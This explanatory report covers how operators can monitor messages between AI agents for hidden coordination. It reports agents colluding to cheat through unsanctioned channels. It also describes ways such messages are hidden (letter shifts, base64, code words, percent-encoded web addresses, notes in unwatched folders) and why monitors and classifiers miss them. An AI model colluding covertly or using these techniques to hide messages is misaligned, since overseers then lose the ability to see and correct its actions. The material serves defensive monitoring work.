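# Monitoring messages between AI agents for simple codes and hidden coordination

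## How do AI agents hide coordination by simple means, and what can a monitor see?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser, and sometimes exchanging messages with other agents. Companies now run groups of agents that divide a job among themselves. A monitor is a person, a program or another AI model that examines the agents' messages, actions or internal states and raises alarms. Some groups of agents have coordinated in ways their operators did not intend. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents under test at OpenAI used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, according to Greenblatt (2026), who took part in an outside investigation. Agents can hide such an exchange without advanced cryptography, by rewriting the text in a reversible way, agreeing on a code word or using a folder that nobody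 watches.

### Permitted and hidden communication

Most messages between agents are ones the operator wants. OpenAI says in its technical report on the July incident that it trains its frontier models to communicate with one another through a collaboration tool. A model can launch a small number of subagents, delegate parts of the task to them and exchange information with them through the tool. This is a sanctioned channel, meaning one that the operator has given the agents for communicating.

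Legitimate teams of agents can be very large. In an experiment at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, 1,000 agents reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). One agent led the other 999. Each worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without internet access. They coordinated through a shared repository of proof files and a shared database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. Anthropic's first attempts at the proof, in earlier work, had failed because agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively.

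Agents that serve different people also need to talk. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested groups in which each user had a separate agent and the agents shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. Blocking an agent from placing the order until it had read its messages rescued more failed orders than rerunning the task. Forbidding all messages would lose much of the benefit of having a group, and a monitor that flagged every exchange would be useless.

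Permitted and hidden coordination are hard to tell apart because they can consist of the same act. A helper in Anthropic's experiment that wrote a note into the shared database was working as designed. In some of OpenAI's training runs, agents also wrote notes into shared infrastructure, often as a memory aid or to test a system. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they were not alone and began to use the service to collaborate. OpenAI found that this happened in rare cases even when it had not enabled the collaboration tool, and it believes the behaviour generalised from training with that tool, where collaboration is rewarded. The notes were a problem because the operator had not intended agents to use that infrastructure to collaborate. A monitor cannot tell this from the note alone, so it has to be given a list of sanctioned channels.

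Off-channel coordination means working together through a place not meant for messages. Its aim can be harmless. Collusion is cooperation towards an end that the operator did not intend or has forbidden, though researchers define it in slightly different ways. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) count a group as colluding when its members have communicated, directly or through intermediaries, and all of them then take an action that harms others. They wanted to require also that the agents would not have acted this way without the communication, but dropped this condition because checking it means rerunning events with a message removed, which a monitor usually cannot do. They do not require that the agents themselves gain, because it is unclear whether language models have consistent preferences. The operator or an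 injured third party judges what counts as harm.

### Encodings, code words and off-channel messages

Suppose an operator asks three agents to check the same invoices independently, so that each can catch the others' mistakes. The operator gives them a status channel for progress reports and forbids them to share verdicts. One agent tries to spare the others the work of checking invoice 12.

A simple encoding is a fixed, reversible rewriting of text that needs little or no secret to undo. For example, an agent might post "jowpjdf 12 jt gjof" in a status channel. Moving each letter back one place in the alphabet gives "invoice 12 is fine". Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits, is another simple encoding.

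A code word is an ordinary word or phrase that has an extra meaning for those who share a convention. For example, three agents might share the convention that "tidy" means "approve this one without reading it". When one of them writes "Invoice 12 looks tidy", nothing in the sentence reveals the extra meaning. But the agents must have acquired the convention somewhere, and if they negotiated it in writing, the negotiation may be easier to find than any later use of the word.

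To send an off-channel message, the agent saves a text file containing "12 is fine, skip it" in the folder of scanned invoices instead of using the status channel. The message is in plain language and is hidden only because nobody expects messages in that folder.

These forms combine easily. OpenAI gives a hypothetical example, modelled on behaviour it saw in training, in which an agent stores a web address on a shared index page. The address's path contains the answer to one test question and a request for the answer to another. The message is off-channel, and it is also lightly encoded because web addresses replace spaces and punctuation with standard codes. Any program that handles web addresses can undo this encoding, so the message is harder to find than to decode.

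Steganography goes beyond these simple forms by hiding a message inside innocent-looking content to conceal that the message exists. Rose and colleagues tested this with blackjack. One agent worked the running card count into natural table talk, and a partner decoded it to decide how much to bet. Steganography and code words overlap, since both give ordinary language a second meaning. But a code word ties one visible expression to one meaning, so repeated use can leave a link between the word and what agents do next. Strong steganography need not leave such a link in the text. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) cites theoretical work showing that agents can in principle make such messages impossible to detect from the text alone.

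Agents can also coordinate tacitly, arriving at the same course of action without sending any message. Rose and colleagues cite research by Sara Fish and colleagues in which pricing agents converged on prices above the competitive level with no instruction to collude. In such a case, a monitor has no message to decode. The distinction between tacit coordination and communication is not entirely sharp, because Rose and colleagues count watching another agent's past actions as a form of communication, and sellers can watch each other's prices.

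A monitor may have little text to work with. In one experiment by Rose and colleagues, two agents had to accept or reject each other's work, but a fault in the set-up cut their messages too short for proper checking. The researchers classed 229 of 480 rounds as collusive, but an agent put the coordination into words in only 2 of those 229. They leave open whether the agents colluded deliberately or just judged badly.

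### The evidence available to a monitor

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well an observer can tell what a system is doing and whether it works as intended, using its actions, outputs and any other available evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now commonly use a language model as the monitor, alongside traditional security and network monitoring. The monitor reviews an agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts), or both. Developers who run the agent's model themselves can also record its activations, the internal numerical states from which it produces text.

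No one of these sources exposes all three simple forms equally well.

| Source | Simple encoding | Code word | Off-channel message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages in sanctioned channels | Visible as odd-looking text, which software can often decode | The word is visible, its second meaning is not | Absent |
| Tool calls | Show the encoding or decoding step, if the agent used a tool for it | Show what agents do after the word appears | Show the agent writing or reading the message |
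| Files and shared storage | Contain any encoded text left there | May contain the agreement about the word | Contain the message itself |
| Network logs | Show encoded text only where the log keeps full addresses or contents | Show little | Show contact with an unexpected service or website |
| Chain of thought | May contain the message before encoding | May explain the convention | May mention the place and the plan |
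| Activations | May indicate collusion, without the message | May indicate collusion, without the meaning | May indicate collusion, without the place |

A monitor that reads only the sanctioned channel has a fair chance of catching encodings, a poor chance of catching code words and no chance of catching messages sent elsewhere. Monitoring tool calls and stored files can catch those other messages, since an agent can hardly leave a note without some action that writes it. Martin reports that in Anthropic's experiment, a classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed all of the agents' actions offline. Checking each command in isolation works well for forbidden writes but poorly for code words, because nobody can tell that "tidy" is a code word from one use without comparing it with other uses and with the approvals that followed.

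Chain of thought is the only source in which an agent may state the hidden meaning of a message outright. OpenAI discovered the improvised channels in its training runs when it later reviewed the chain of thought, and it now aims to monitor the reasoning in all workloads that connect a model to tools. It is also adding sensors on the host machines and a common baseline of network and access monitoring, which is sensible because an agent may act without writing down why. Taylor and colleagues find that many properties that make agents monitorable are weakening in frontier models, some faster than the researchers had expected.

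When the messages between agents don't reveal coordination, a monitor can examine the agents' activations, which are their internal states. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on activations that gives each agent a score. The score may help an investigator decide which agent to examine, but it does not show what a code word such as "tidy" means or where a file is.

A monitor cannot make up for missing messages by reading the available ones more skilfully. Mohsin and Rahman simulated committees in which some agents had secret instructions to steer a vote. Colluders with partners also had a private channel that the monitor could not see. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. Even a monitor that knew every member's public position in every round caught only 5% of the attempts when it was allowed false alarms on 1% of innocent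 discussions. A developer who could give the monitor access to the private channel would gain more from doing so than from improving how it reads the public one.

### Measuring a monitor

Figures like that 5% only make sense together with the false alarms behind them. Take 10,000 messages, of which 100 really contain hidden coordination, and a monitor that sorts them as follows (the numbers are invented):

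| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden coordination | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Innocent | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

- Recall is the share of real cases that the monitor flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags: 198 of 9,900, or 2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real: 80 of 278, or about 29%.
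- The base rate is the share of all cases that are real before any monitoring: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.

Even with a false-positive rate of 2%, seven in ten of these alarms are false because innocent messages far outnumber real cases. The same monitor's precision therefore changes with the base rate, which matters a great deal when it checks millions of messages.

The table describes the monitor at a single setting. Most monitors give each case a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more real cases but also more innocent ones. Mohsin and Rahman first choose a maximum false-alarm rate, such as 1% of innocent episodes, then set the threshold to stay within it and report the recall at that threshold.

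Many papers give a different figure, the AUROC. It is the probability that the monitor scores a random real case above a random innocent one, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 100 real and 9,900 innocent messages above form 990,000 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.9 would mean that the real message had the higher score in 891,000 of them (a tie counts as half). The name, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", comes from an equivalent definition. If R(f) is the recall that the monitor reaches at false-positive rate f, then

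AUROC = ∫₀¹ R(f) df,

the area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate.

AUROC gives equal weight to every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, including rates of 30% or 60% that no operator would tolerate. The range from 0 to 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to the total. A monitor could therefore catch nothing at false-positive rates up to 1%, catch everything just above that, and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

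Real monitors show milder versions of this. Among those that Mohsin and Rahman tested before the committee vote, one probe had an AUROC of 0.91 but a recall of 0.45 at a 1% false-positive rate. A probe trained on an earlier benchmark had an AUROC of 0.76 and a recall of 0.07 at that rate. An AI judge that only read the conversation had a lower AUROC, 0.67, but a higher recall, 0.25. An operator who chose between the judge and the second probe by AUROC would have picked the one with the lower recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

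AUROC also doesn't reflect the choice of threshold, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If real cases start to score lower but still mostly above the innocent ones, AUROC barely changes, but a threshold chosen earlier may now miss many of them. Mohsin and Rahman cite an experiment by Aritra Das and colleagues in which a probe's recall at a fixed threshold fell but its AUROC hardly changed when colluding agents knew the probe was monitoring them.

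Recall at a strict false-positive rate is the more useful measure, but measuring it requires many innocent cases. A 1% rate means 19 false alarms among the 1,900 innocent episodes in Mohsin and Rahman's main set, and a 0.1% rate means about four in their extended set of 3,894. Rose and colleagues report a recall of 0.38 at a 1% false-positive rate for their best method on a set of unfamiliar tasks, but this figure is rough because the set has only 36 honest runs, and a single false alarm would already be almost 3%.

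The choice of innocent cases matters as much as their number. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt a published detector that flags an agent when its activations drift from normal. At its own threshold, it flagged 88% of colluders, 76% of agents that used a private channel honestly, and 19% of agents with no special instructions. If the last group were the only innocent cases tested, the detector would look like a usable if noisy monitor.

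## How can software recognise and decode a simple encoding?

A program can undo a simple encoding without knowing who wrote the message or why. It usually finds strings that might be encoded, measures them, runs standard decoders on them and scores how closely the output resembles language. It then repeats these steps on the output in case the sender encoded the text more than once. CyberChef, a free data-analysis tool from the British intelligence agency GCHQ, automates most of this in an operation called Magic.

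### Finding candidate strings

Many encodings have a recognisable shape. Base64 writes every three bytes as four characters from a set of 64 (letters, digits, plus and slash), with equals signs to fill up the last group if needed. Hexadecimal writes each byte as two characters from 0–9 and a–f. CyberChef describes such shapes with regular expressions, which are search patterns that match text of a given form.

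A pattern loose enough to catch short encoded messages also matches some ordinary words. CyberChef's pattern for standard base64 accepts any run of letters and digits whose length is a multiple of four, so it matches the word "approved". The patterns in the guide *cyberchef recipes* avoid most such matches by requiring a run of at least 30 characters for base64 and at least 10 for hexadecimal. But the message "12 is fine, skip it" becomes `MTIgaXMgZmluZSwgc2tpcCBpdA==` in base64, which is 28 characters long and too short for that search to find. Agents' notes to each other can easily be this short. The loose pattern is therefore better for a monitor, provided that later steps can discard the false matches with little computation.

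### Entropy and the index of coincidence

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a string uses its characters. If character i makes up a share pᵢ of the string, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

in bits per character. One character repeated throughout gives 0, and n different characters in equal numbers give log₂ n.

The index of coincidence, which the American cryptographer William Friedman introduced in the early 1920s, is the probability that two letters picked at random from a text are the same. Suppose that letter i occurs Fᵢ times among N letters. There are Fᵢ ways to pick the first copy and Fᵢ − 1 ways to pick the second, out of N(N − 1) ways to pick any two letters, so

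IC = Σ Fᵢ(Fᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

The index of coincidence is the chance that two letters picked at random from a text are the same. It is 0.0686 for long English texts, according to a Michigan Tech course page, and 1/26, or about 0.0385, for random letters. The English letter frequencies behind the first figure also give an entropy of about 4.1 bits per letter. The table compares these values with those for long random strings in other character sets.

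| Long string of | Entropy (bits per character) | Index of coincidence |
|---|---|---|
| English letters | 4.1 | 0.069 |
| English letters after a letter shift | 4.1 | 0.069 |
| Random letters | 4.7 | 0.038 |
| Random hexadecimal | 4.0 | 0.063 |
| Random base64 | 6.0 | 0.016 |
| Random bytes | 8.0 | 0.004 |

Long base64 strings stand out on both measures. Hexadecimal uses only 16 characters, so its entropy is too low to trigger a high-entropy alarm, and software has to find it with the search pattern instead.

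A letter shift changes neither measure. Moving every letter three places turns each E into an H, so the new text has as many Hs as the old one had Es, and the same goes for every other letter. Both formulas then add up the same numbers in a different order. In Michigan Tech's example, a 205-letter quotation from the computer scientist Tony Hoare has an index of about 0.068 both before and after a shift of three. Gibberish with the index of English is therefore probably English with its letters swapped. A Vigenère cipher, which uses a keyword to vary the shift from letter to letter, lowers the index of the same quotation to 0.042.

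### Trying the decoders

There are only 26 possible letter shifts, counting the one that changes nothing, so a program can try them all. It compares the letter counts of each result with those of normal English, using Pearson's chi-squared statistic:

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² / Eᵢ,

where Oᵢ is how often letter i occurs and Eᵢ is how often it would occur in English text of that length. The lowest score wins. Here are three of the 26 results for "jowpjdf 12 jt gjof", the shifted invoice message from the earlier example, scored against Michigan Tech's letter frequencies:

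| Places moved back | Letters | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | jowpjdf jt gjof | 964 |
| 1 | invoice is fine | 29 |
| 2 | hmunhbd hr ehmd | 42 |

The other 23 shifts all score above 42. The method finds the right shift using only 13 letters, although the second-best shift produces meaningless text and scores not much worse.

For other encodings, CyberChef runs every decoder whose pattern matched and explores each output as a separate branch. A branch scores better if it begins with the signature of a known file type, is valid UTF-8 (the standard way of storing text as bytes) or has low entropy. CyberChef also applies the chi-squared test to all the bytes, including punctuation and digits, using frequencies from Wikipedia in 38 languages by default. Terse notes between agents, full of brackets and equals signs, may have quite different frequencies, so an operator would benefit from adding reference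 counts from the agents' own permitted messages.

The program then searches each branch for further patterns, so it can decode a hexadecimal string inside a base64 string. rxchef, a reimplementation of CyberChef, stops after three levels by default. It can also keep only results that contain a known word or pattern, which is useful when the agents' names or the test question numbers are known in advance.

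The limit on depth matters because some decoders create many new branches at each level. In its intensive mode, CyberChef tries all 255 ways of scrambling the data with a single repeated byte, plus seven rotations of the bits, creating 262 new branches from each existing one. Three levels would produce about 18 million branches for one string. A monitor checking millions of messages can run the pattern-based decoders on all of them and use the exhaustive search only on strings that already look suspicious.

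A language model offers another score, perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words),

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to an even choice among 20 tokens at every step. Perplexity should separate "invoice is fine" from "hmunhbd hr ehmd" much more sharply than letter counts do, because the model has learned words and their order.

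Perplexity is less useful for flagging raw messages. Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, tested monitors on 126 scenarios, 81 of which contained an attack that tried to make an agent encode a secret and send it out. A perplexity check on the output had an AUROC of 0.518, hardly better than chance. Some encodings in the study leave fluent text, which there is no reason to expect would have high perplexity. An agent can also hand the encoding to a tool, so the encoded string never appears in its reply. A monitor that checks only replies would miss these cases, so it also needs to check the arguments of tool calls.

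### A message in a web address

OpenAI's hypothetical example of a message on a shared index page shows what decoding adds. The last part of the web address reads:

`agent-07%3A%20answer%28Q12%29%3D42%3B%20need%20answer%28Q19%29%3D%3F`

This scheme, called percent-encoding, writes each replaced character as a percent sign followed by its byte value in hexadecimal, so `%20` is a space, `%3A` a colon and `%3D` an equals sign. One pass of a standard decoder returns the message that OpenAI gives: "agent-07: answer(Q12)=42; need answer(Q19)=?"

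The encoding leaves every letter readable, but a filter on the raw text can still fail. A search for "need answer" finds nothing because `%20` separates the two words. A whole-word search for "answer" can also fail, because many search tools count digits as part of a word and the zero in `%20` comes directly before the "a". The searches for long runs of base64 or hexadecimal characters find nothing either. A check for high entropy would rate the encoded string as less suspicious than the decoded message, since the string has 4.1 bits per character and the message has 4.4. The string's entropy is lower because it repeats percent signs, 2s and 3s.

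Percent signs alone are weak evidence of a hidden message, because search queries and file names with spaces often contain them. The decoded text is much stronger evidence, because it contains a sender's label, an answer and a question, which are odd things to find in a page address. If the operator supplies the list of test questions, software can check whether Q12 and Q19 are on it. The message's location also adds to the evidence, since other agents can read the index page. A monitor could also test whether the address leads to a real page.

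Software can also check whether a web address is new, which requires no decoding. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, ChatGPT freely opens addresses that OpenAI's web crawler has already encountered, but OpenAI treats an address that ChatGPT makes up on the spot as unsafe, to stop private data leaking out in web addresses. An address made up to carry a note between agents would also be missing from the crawler's index, but so would many harmless ones, such as the results page of an unusual search. A new address is therefore better treated as a reason to try decoding it than as proof of a message.

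### Data hidden in domain-name lookups

Security teams have long dealt with text hidden in names. Before a computer connects to a website, it uses the domain name system (DNS) to translate the site's name into a numeric address. Whoever runs a domain can receive the lookups for names under it, so malware can smuggle data out by writing it into the names it looks up. Messages in web addresses pose a similar problem, as do messages in directory names like those OpenAI's agents used in July.

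One obvious test is to measure the entropy of a domain name, which cannot exceed 6 bits per character because a name can use about 64 different characters. *Monitoring Security of Enterprise Hosts via DNS Data Analysis* (2022) measured a week of DNS lookups at two organisations and found that more than 90% of the names had an entropy below 4, and fewer than 0.1% were above 5. An alarm set at 5 would rarely go off, but it would be unreliable. One harmless lookup for a Google service scored 5.27, and malicious names did not always score higher than innocent ones.

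The volume of hidden traffic turned out to matter more. *Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol* (2017) added four kinds of hidden traffic to a week of real DNS logs. Two came from tunnelling tools, which send web browsing or whole files through DNS lookups, and two from malware that sent far less data, such as stolen card numbers. Two earlier detection methods, one of them based on entropy, caught both tunnelling tools but missed both pieces of malware. The difference in mean entropy that the entropy-based method relies on was about 1.7 bits for each tunnelling tool, but only 0.10 and 0.02 bits for the malware. The paper's new method caught all four.

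Agents that only occasionally exchange an answer are more like the malware than the tunnelling tools. Their notes would barely change an average over thousands of web addresses. A monitor is more likely to detect the notes if it decodes each name separately and also groups names by destination, so that twenty unusual addresses on one index page count as one pattern.

### Short strings and innocent data

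Entropy is unreliable for short strings. A string of 20 characters cannot exceed log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits per character, even if no character repeats, and that is barely above the figure for long English text. An alarm set at 5 bits can never go off for a string of fewer than 32 characters. The 28-character base64 string above has an entropy of 4.3 bits per character, against 3.3 for the message inside it, but software can detect this difference only if the threshold depends on length. The index of coincidence is just as unreliable. For the 13 letters of "invoice is fine" it is 0.10, about 50% above the normal English value.

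Very short strings can have two sensible readings. Shifting each letter of "cheer" forward seven places in the alphabet gives "jolly", and no statistic can show which word the sender meant.

Long strings cause a different problem, because much of the data that software agents handle looks encoded for ordinary technical reasons. The version-control program Git labels each saved change with 40 hexadecimal characters. Programs use hashes, fixed-length fingerprints of files, to check that a download is intact. Images are often sent as base64, and compressed files come close to the maximum entropy of 8 bits per byte.

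Trial decoding can often show what a string contains. A decoded image starts with a known signature, and a program can unpack a compressed file and examine its contents. A common type of hash has 64 hexadecimal characters, which decode to 32 bytes. Plain English text uses only the lower half of the 256 possible byte values, and the chance that 32 random bytes all fall in that half is about one in four billion. But a random identifier of eight hexadecimal characters decodes to only four bytes, and one in 16 such identifiers would pass the same test. The language score would then be based on only four characters.

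The monitor will fail to decode some data, including anything the sender encrypted properly. It can then only record that random-looking material passed between two agents and check whether their task explains it.

Successful decoding does not prove wrongdoing, since agents often have good reasons to encode text. Revankar and colleagues tested an activation probe that did far better than perplexity on their 126 scenarios, with an AUROC of 0.918. But on harmless encoding tasks, its false-positive rate was 0% when the agent ran on Qwen-7B, 18.8% on Mistral-7B and 100% on Phi-3.5. An alarm triggered by encoding alone would be useless on Phi-3.5. The decoded content is better evidence, because a monitor can compare it with what the agent was supposed to send.

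### Language models as decoders

In early 2025, a language model reading encoded text directly would have been an unreliable substitute for the pipeline. The best model in *CipherBank* (2025), a test of classical ciphers, scored 45.14 out of 100. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) tested letter shifts. At a shift of 12, OpenAI's GPT-4o got at most 36% of the texts exactly right, and three smaller open models got none right.

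Software can now decode common encodings fairly easily. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three small commercial models texts containing a message in base64 or hexadecimal. Each model recovered 86 or 87 of the 87 base64 messages and 53 to 55 of the 56 hexadecimal ones. However, the models had been told which encoding to expect, while a monitor must first detect that a text contains an encoded message.

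Specialised safety classifiers can fail even when told which encoding a message uses. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, two models that flag harmful requests to chatbots. In plain text, the models flagged 98 and 99 of 100 harmful requests. The researchers then rewrote the requests in twelve encodings and ciphers, including base64, hexadecimal and several letter shifts, and named the encoding in each prompt. Neither model flagged more than 2 of the 100 requests in any of the twelve, and they usually flagged none. Both models are fairly small, and a frontier model would probably do better. Zhang and colleagues also cite a system called DecipherGuard, which corrects much of this weakness by decoding the prompt before classifying it.

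Language models are weaker still when a sender stacks several encodings. For *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH*, Kim, Cui and colleagues (2026) collected 634 malicious scripts and asked models to find the web addresses, domains, IP addresses and file names in them without running the code. They sorted these items by how much work it takes to recover them. The table shows the share of items that a leading model and a small model found.

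| How the script contained the item | Items | GPT-5.6 Terra | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In plain text | 858 | 91.7% | 66.9% |
| Split or reordered, one step to reassemble | 230 | 90.9% | 27.8% |
| Encoded, one step to decode | 85 | 82.4% | 16.5% |
| Two steps | 156 | 69.9% | 2.6% |
| Three or more steps | 21 | 19.0% | 0% |
| Built by the script's own logic | 1,230 | 35.4% | 1.5% |

The row for three or more steps has only 21 items, so 19% means four of them. These scripts are also far longer than most messages between agents. Even so, a conventional program can decode every item in the middle four rows, including the 17 deeply nested ones that GPT-5.6 Terra missed, because Kim and colleagues used a fixed decoder to sort the items and put exactly those it could recover in these rows. The model is useful in the last row, where the fixed decoder recovers nothing.

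Decoding tools and language models work well together. When Kim and colleagues gave a small model some simple decoding tools and trained it on the task, its precision rose from 31% to 48%. Without such help, small models that could not recover an item often repeated examples from their instructions instead, and a monitor that did this would report messages nobody had sent. Some models may also refuse the task. Kim and colleagues had to leave out Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 because both refused to process the malicious scripts.

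A language model may also make the subtler mistake of correcting a message as it decodes it. Tailor and colleagues changed one character in each of 58 messages hidden in ordinary text, for example turning "me" into "ne". Gemini-3.5-Flash returned the original message in 44 cases and the altered one in four, presumably because the original made more sense. In monitoring, changing Q12 to Q19 could lead to the wrong conclusion about which agent cheated on which question. It is safer to decode the text with a conventional decoder, keep the raw string beside it as evidence, and use the language model only to interpret the decoded message.

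## What has spam filtering learned about senders who keep changing their wording?

Email providers have spent decades filtering spam from senders who reword it to get through. Early filters searched for fixed words such as "Viagra" and "unsubscribe". But according to MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003), these words also occur in legitimate mail, and spammers soon switched to spellings such as "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe". Filters have since moved from word lists to statistics and now rely heavily on evidence outside the text. Operators of AI agents can borrow some of these methods, but they lack the labelled examples that made the methods work for email.

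### The naive Bayes filter

Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, replaced hand-written rules with a calculation based on messages that people had already sorted into junk and legitimate mail. The filter starts with the odds that any message is spam. It then multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each word, which is how many times more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail:

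P(spam | words) / P(legitimate | words) = P(spam) / P(legitimate) × Π P(wᵢ | spam) / P(wᵢ | legitimate)

The method is called naive because it assumes that words occur independently of each other within each kind of mail. Words such as "money" and "back" often occur together, so the probabilities are unreliable. They can still separate spam from other mail well.

If one message in five is spam, the prior odds that the message "Cheap Viagra tonight" is spam are 1 to 4, or 0.25. The word frequencies below are invented.

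| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Viagra | 4% | 0.1% | 40 |
| tonight | 0.5% | 2% | 0.25 |

The posterior odds are 0.25 × 6 × 40 × 0.25 = 15, which is a probability of 15/16, or about 94%. The word "tonight" lowers the odds because it is more common in legitimate mail. Sahami and colleagues' filter would have delivered this message because it required a probability of 99.9%, to avoid losing legitimate mail. The filter in Graham's *A Plan for Spam* (2002), an essay that popularised the method, had a threshold of 90% and would have blocked it.

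Graham, a programmer, first spent six months writing rules by hand. A search for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam with 1.2% false positives, but stricter rules to catch the last few percent flagged more and more innocent mail. His later statistical filter, trained on about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000, with no false positives. It also found clues that few people would think of, such as "ff0000", the web code for bright red.

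### Altered spellings and lookalike characters

If the sender writes "V1agra" instead, a person still understands the message, but the filter has no record of the word. Graham gives unknown words a spam probability of 0.4, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 0.67. The odds fall to 0.25 × 6 × 0.67 × 0.25 = 0.25, or a probability of 20%, and the message gets through.

The altered spelling works only until recipients report enough of these messages. "V1agra" then becomes stronger evidence of spam than "Viagra", because legitimate senders hardly ever write it. Graham caps the spam probability for any one word at 0.99, a likelihood ratio of 99. With that ratio, the odds that the altered message is spam are 37 to 1, a probability of 97%, compared with 94% for the correct spelling.

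The sender can respond with another spelling, for example by replacing letters with homoglyphs. These are characters that look alike but that computers store as different numbers, such as the Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a". If each letter of a six-letter word had three lookalikes, the word would have 4⁶ = 4,096 spellings, and a filter that counts words would have to learn each one separately. Google (2023) also lists invisible characters and keyword stuffing among spammers' tricks.

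A spam filter can normalise text before counting words, by replacing each lookalike character with a standard letter and deleting invisible characters. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard numbering of characters, publishes a table of easily confused characters that a filter can use to make the replacements. Normalising takes little computation, and a monitor of agents could do it before searching messages for forbidden words.

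Normalising can also damage innocent text. A rule that changes the digit in "V1agra" to a letter could corrupt "Q12", and replacing Cyrillic letters would garble genuine Russian. Normalising also erases the odd spelling that made "V1agra" suspicious. It is therefore better to keep the original text and record each replacement as evidence.

### RETVec and Gmail's later filters

The other repair is to build the classifier on characters, so that it treats an altered spelling much like the original. Google's RETVec does this (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). It writes each character's Unicode number as 24 binary digits, for up to 16 characters per word, and a small neural network turns these digits into 256 numbers that represent the word. During training, the researchers made random typos in up to a quarter of a word's characters and adjusted the network until versions of the same word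 had similar numbers. The spam classifier works from these numbers, and no word is unknown to it because any string of characters produces a result.

Bursztein and colleagues tested this with three automated attacks that altered the spelling of news articles. The classifier sorted the articles into four topics, so guessing would score about 25%. With RETVec, the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 51.7%. With SentencePiece, a common method that splits words into familiar pieces, it fell from 89.8% to 25.8%. Learning from characters helped, but the attacks still succeeded against RETVec 45% of the time.

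When Google put RETVec into Gmail's spam classifier, it reported a 38% better detection rate and 19.4% fewer false positives. According to Bursztein and colleagues, the 38% is the share of previously missed spam that the new model caught. TechRepublic's *Gmail Spam Filter Breakdown Affects 1.8B Users* (2026) misleadingly reports it as 38% more spam detected. Recall rose by only about 0.51 percentage points at a false-positive rate of 0.80%. Together, the 38% and the rise in recall imply that the old model missed about 1.3% of spam and the new one about 0.8%. The drop in false positives must come from a separate comparison, since this one held the false-positive rate fixed.

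Google's more recent figures are harder to interpret. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, reports that a new language model trained on spam, malware and phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or money) blocks 20% more spam than before and reviews 1,000 times as many user reports. Google's *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025) reports that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of phishing and malware attempts, a figure Google was already using in 2019. TechRepublic puts Gmail's volume at over 15 billion unwanted messages a day, so a miss rate of 0.1% would let through about 15 million a day. Google doesn't give a false-positive rate with any of these figures.

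Comparisons between vendors are no more reliable. In an early 2026 benchmark, Microsoft (2026) found that its product missed fewer serious threats than every rival it evaluated. Proofpoint, a competitor, counted 408 missed threats per 1,000 users for Microsoft and 238 for Cisco.

### Evidence that does not depend on wording

Sahami and colleagues found early on that evidence outside the text could help more than better text analysis. They tested three versions of their filter on 251 messages:

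| Evidence used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 97.1% | 94.3% |
| Words and about 35 typical phrases | 97.6% | 94.3% |
| Words, phrases and about 20 other features | 100% | 98.3% |

The other features included the type of domain the sender used, the time of day and whether the message came through a mailing list. The test was small, and results were worse in ordinary use. In one user's next week of mail, the full method caught 36 of 45 junk messages and wrongly flagged three legitimate ones.

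Modern filters also use sender reputation, a record of how an address, domain or server has behaved before. Providers must authenticate senders, or a spammer could use someone else's reputation. Google advises bulk senders to keep the share of their mail that users report as spam below 0.1% and to avoid reaching 0.3%, according to Leave Me Alone, a company that sells email tools. Reputation also gives attackers a reason to forge trusted names. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) describes malicious messages that spoofed the domains of familiar business services, and warns that security overrides, which exempt some mail from the usual checks, are risky.

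Links are harder to vary than wording because they must lead somewhere the spammer can use. Graham predicted that filters would reduce spam to a bland sentence and a link, so classifying it would depend mostly on the web address. Gmail now checks links with Safe Browsing, Google's system for finding suspicious addresses. Investigators can also disrupt the sites themselves. In March 2026, Microsoft, Europol and others disrupted the infrastructure of a phishing platform called Tycoon2FA, and attacks pointing to it fell by 15% that month.

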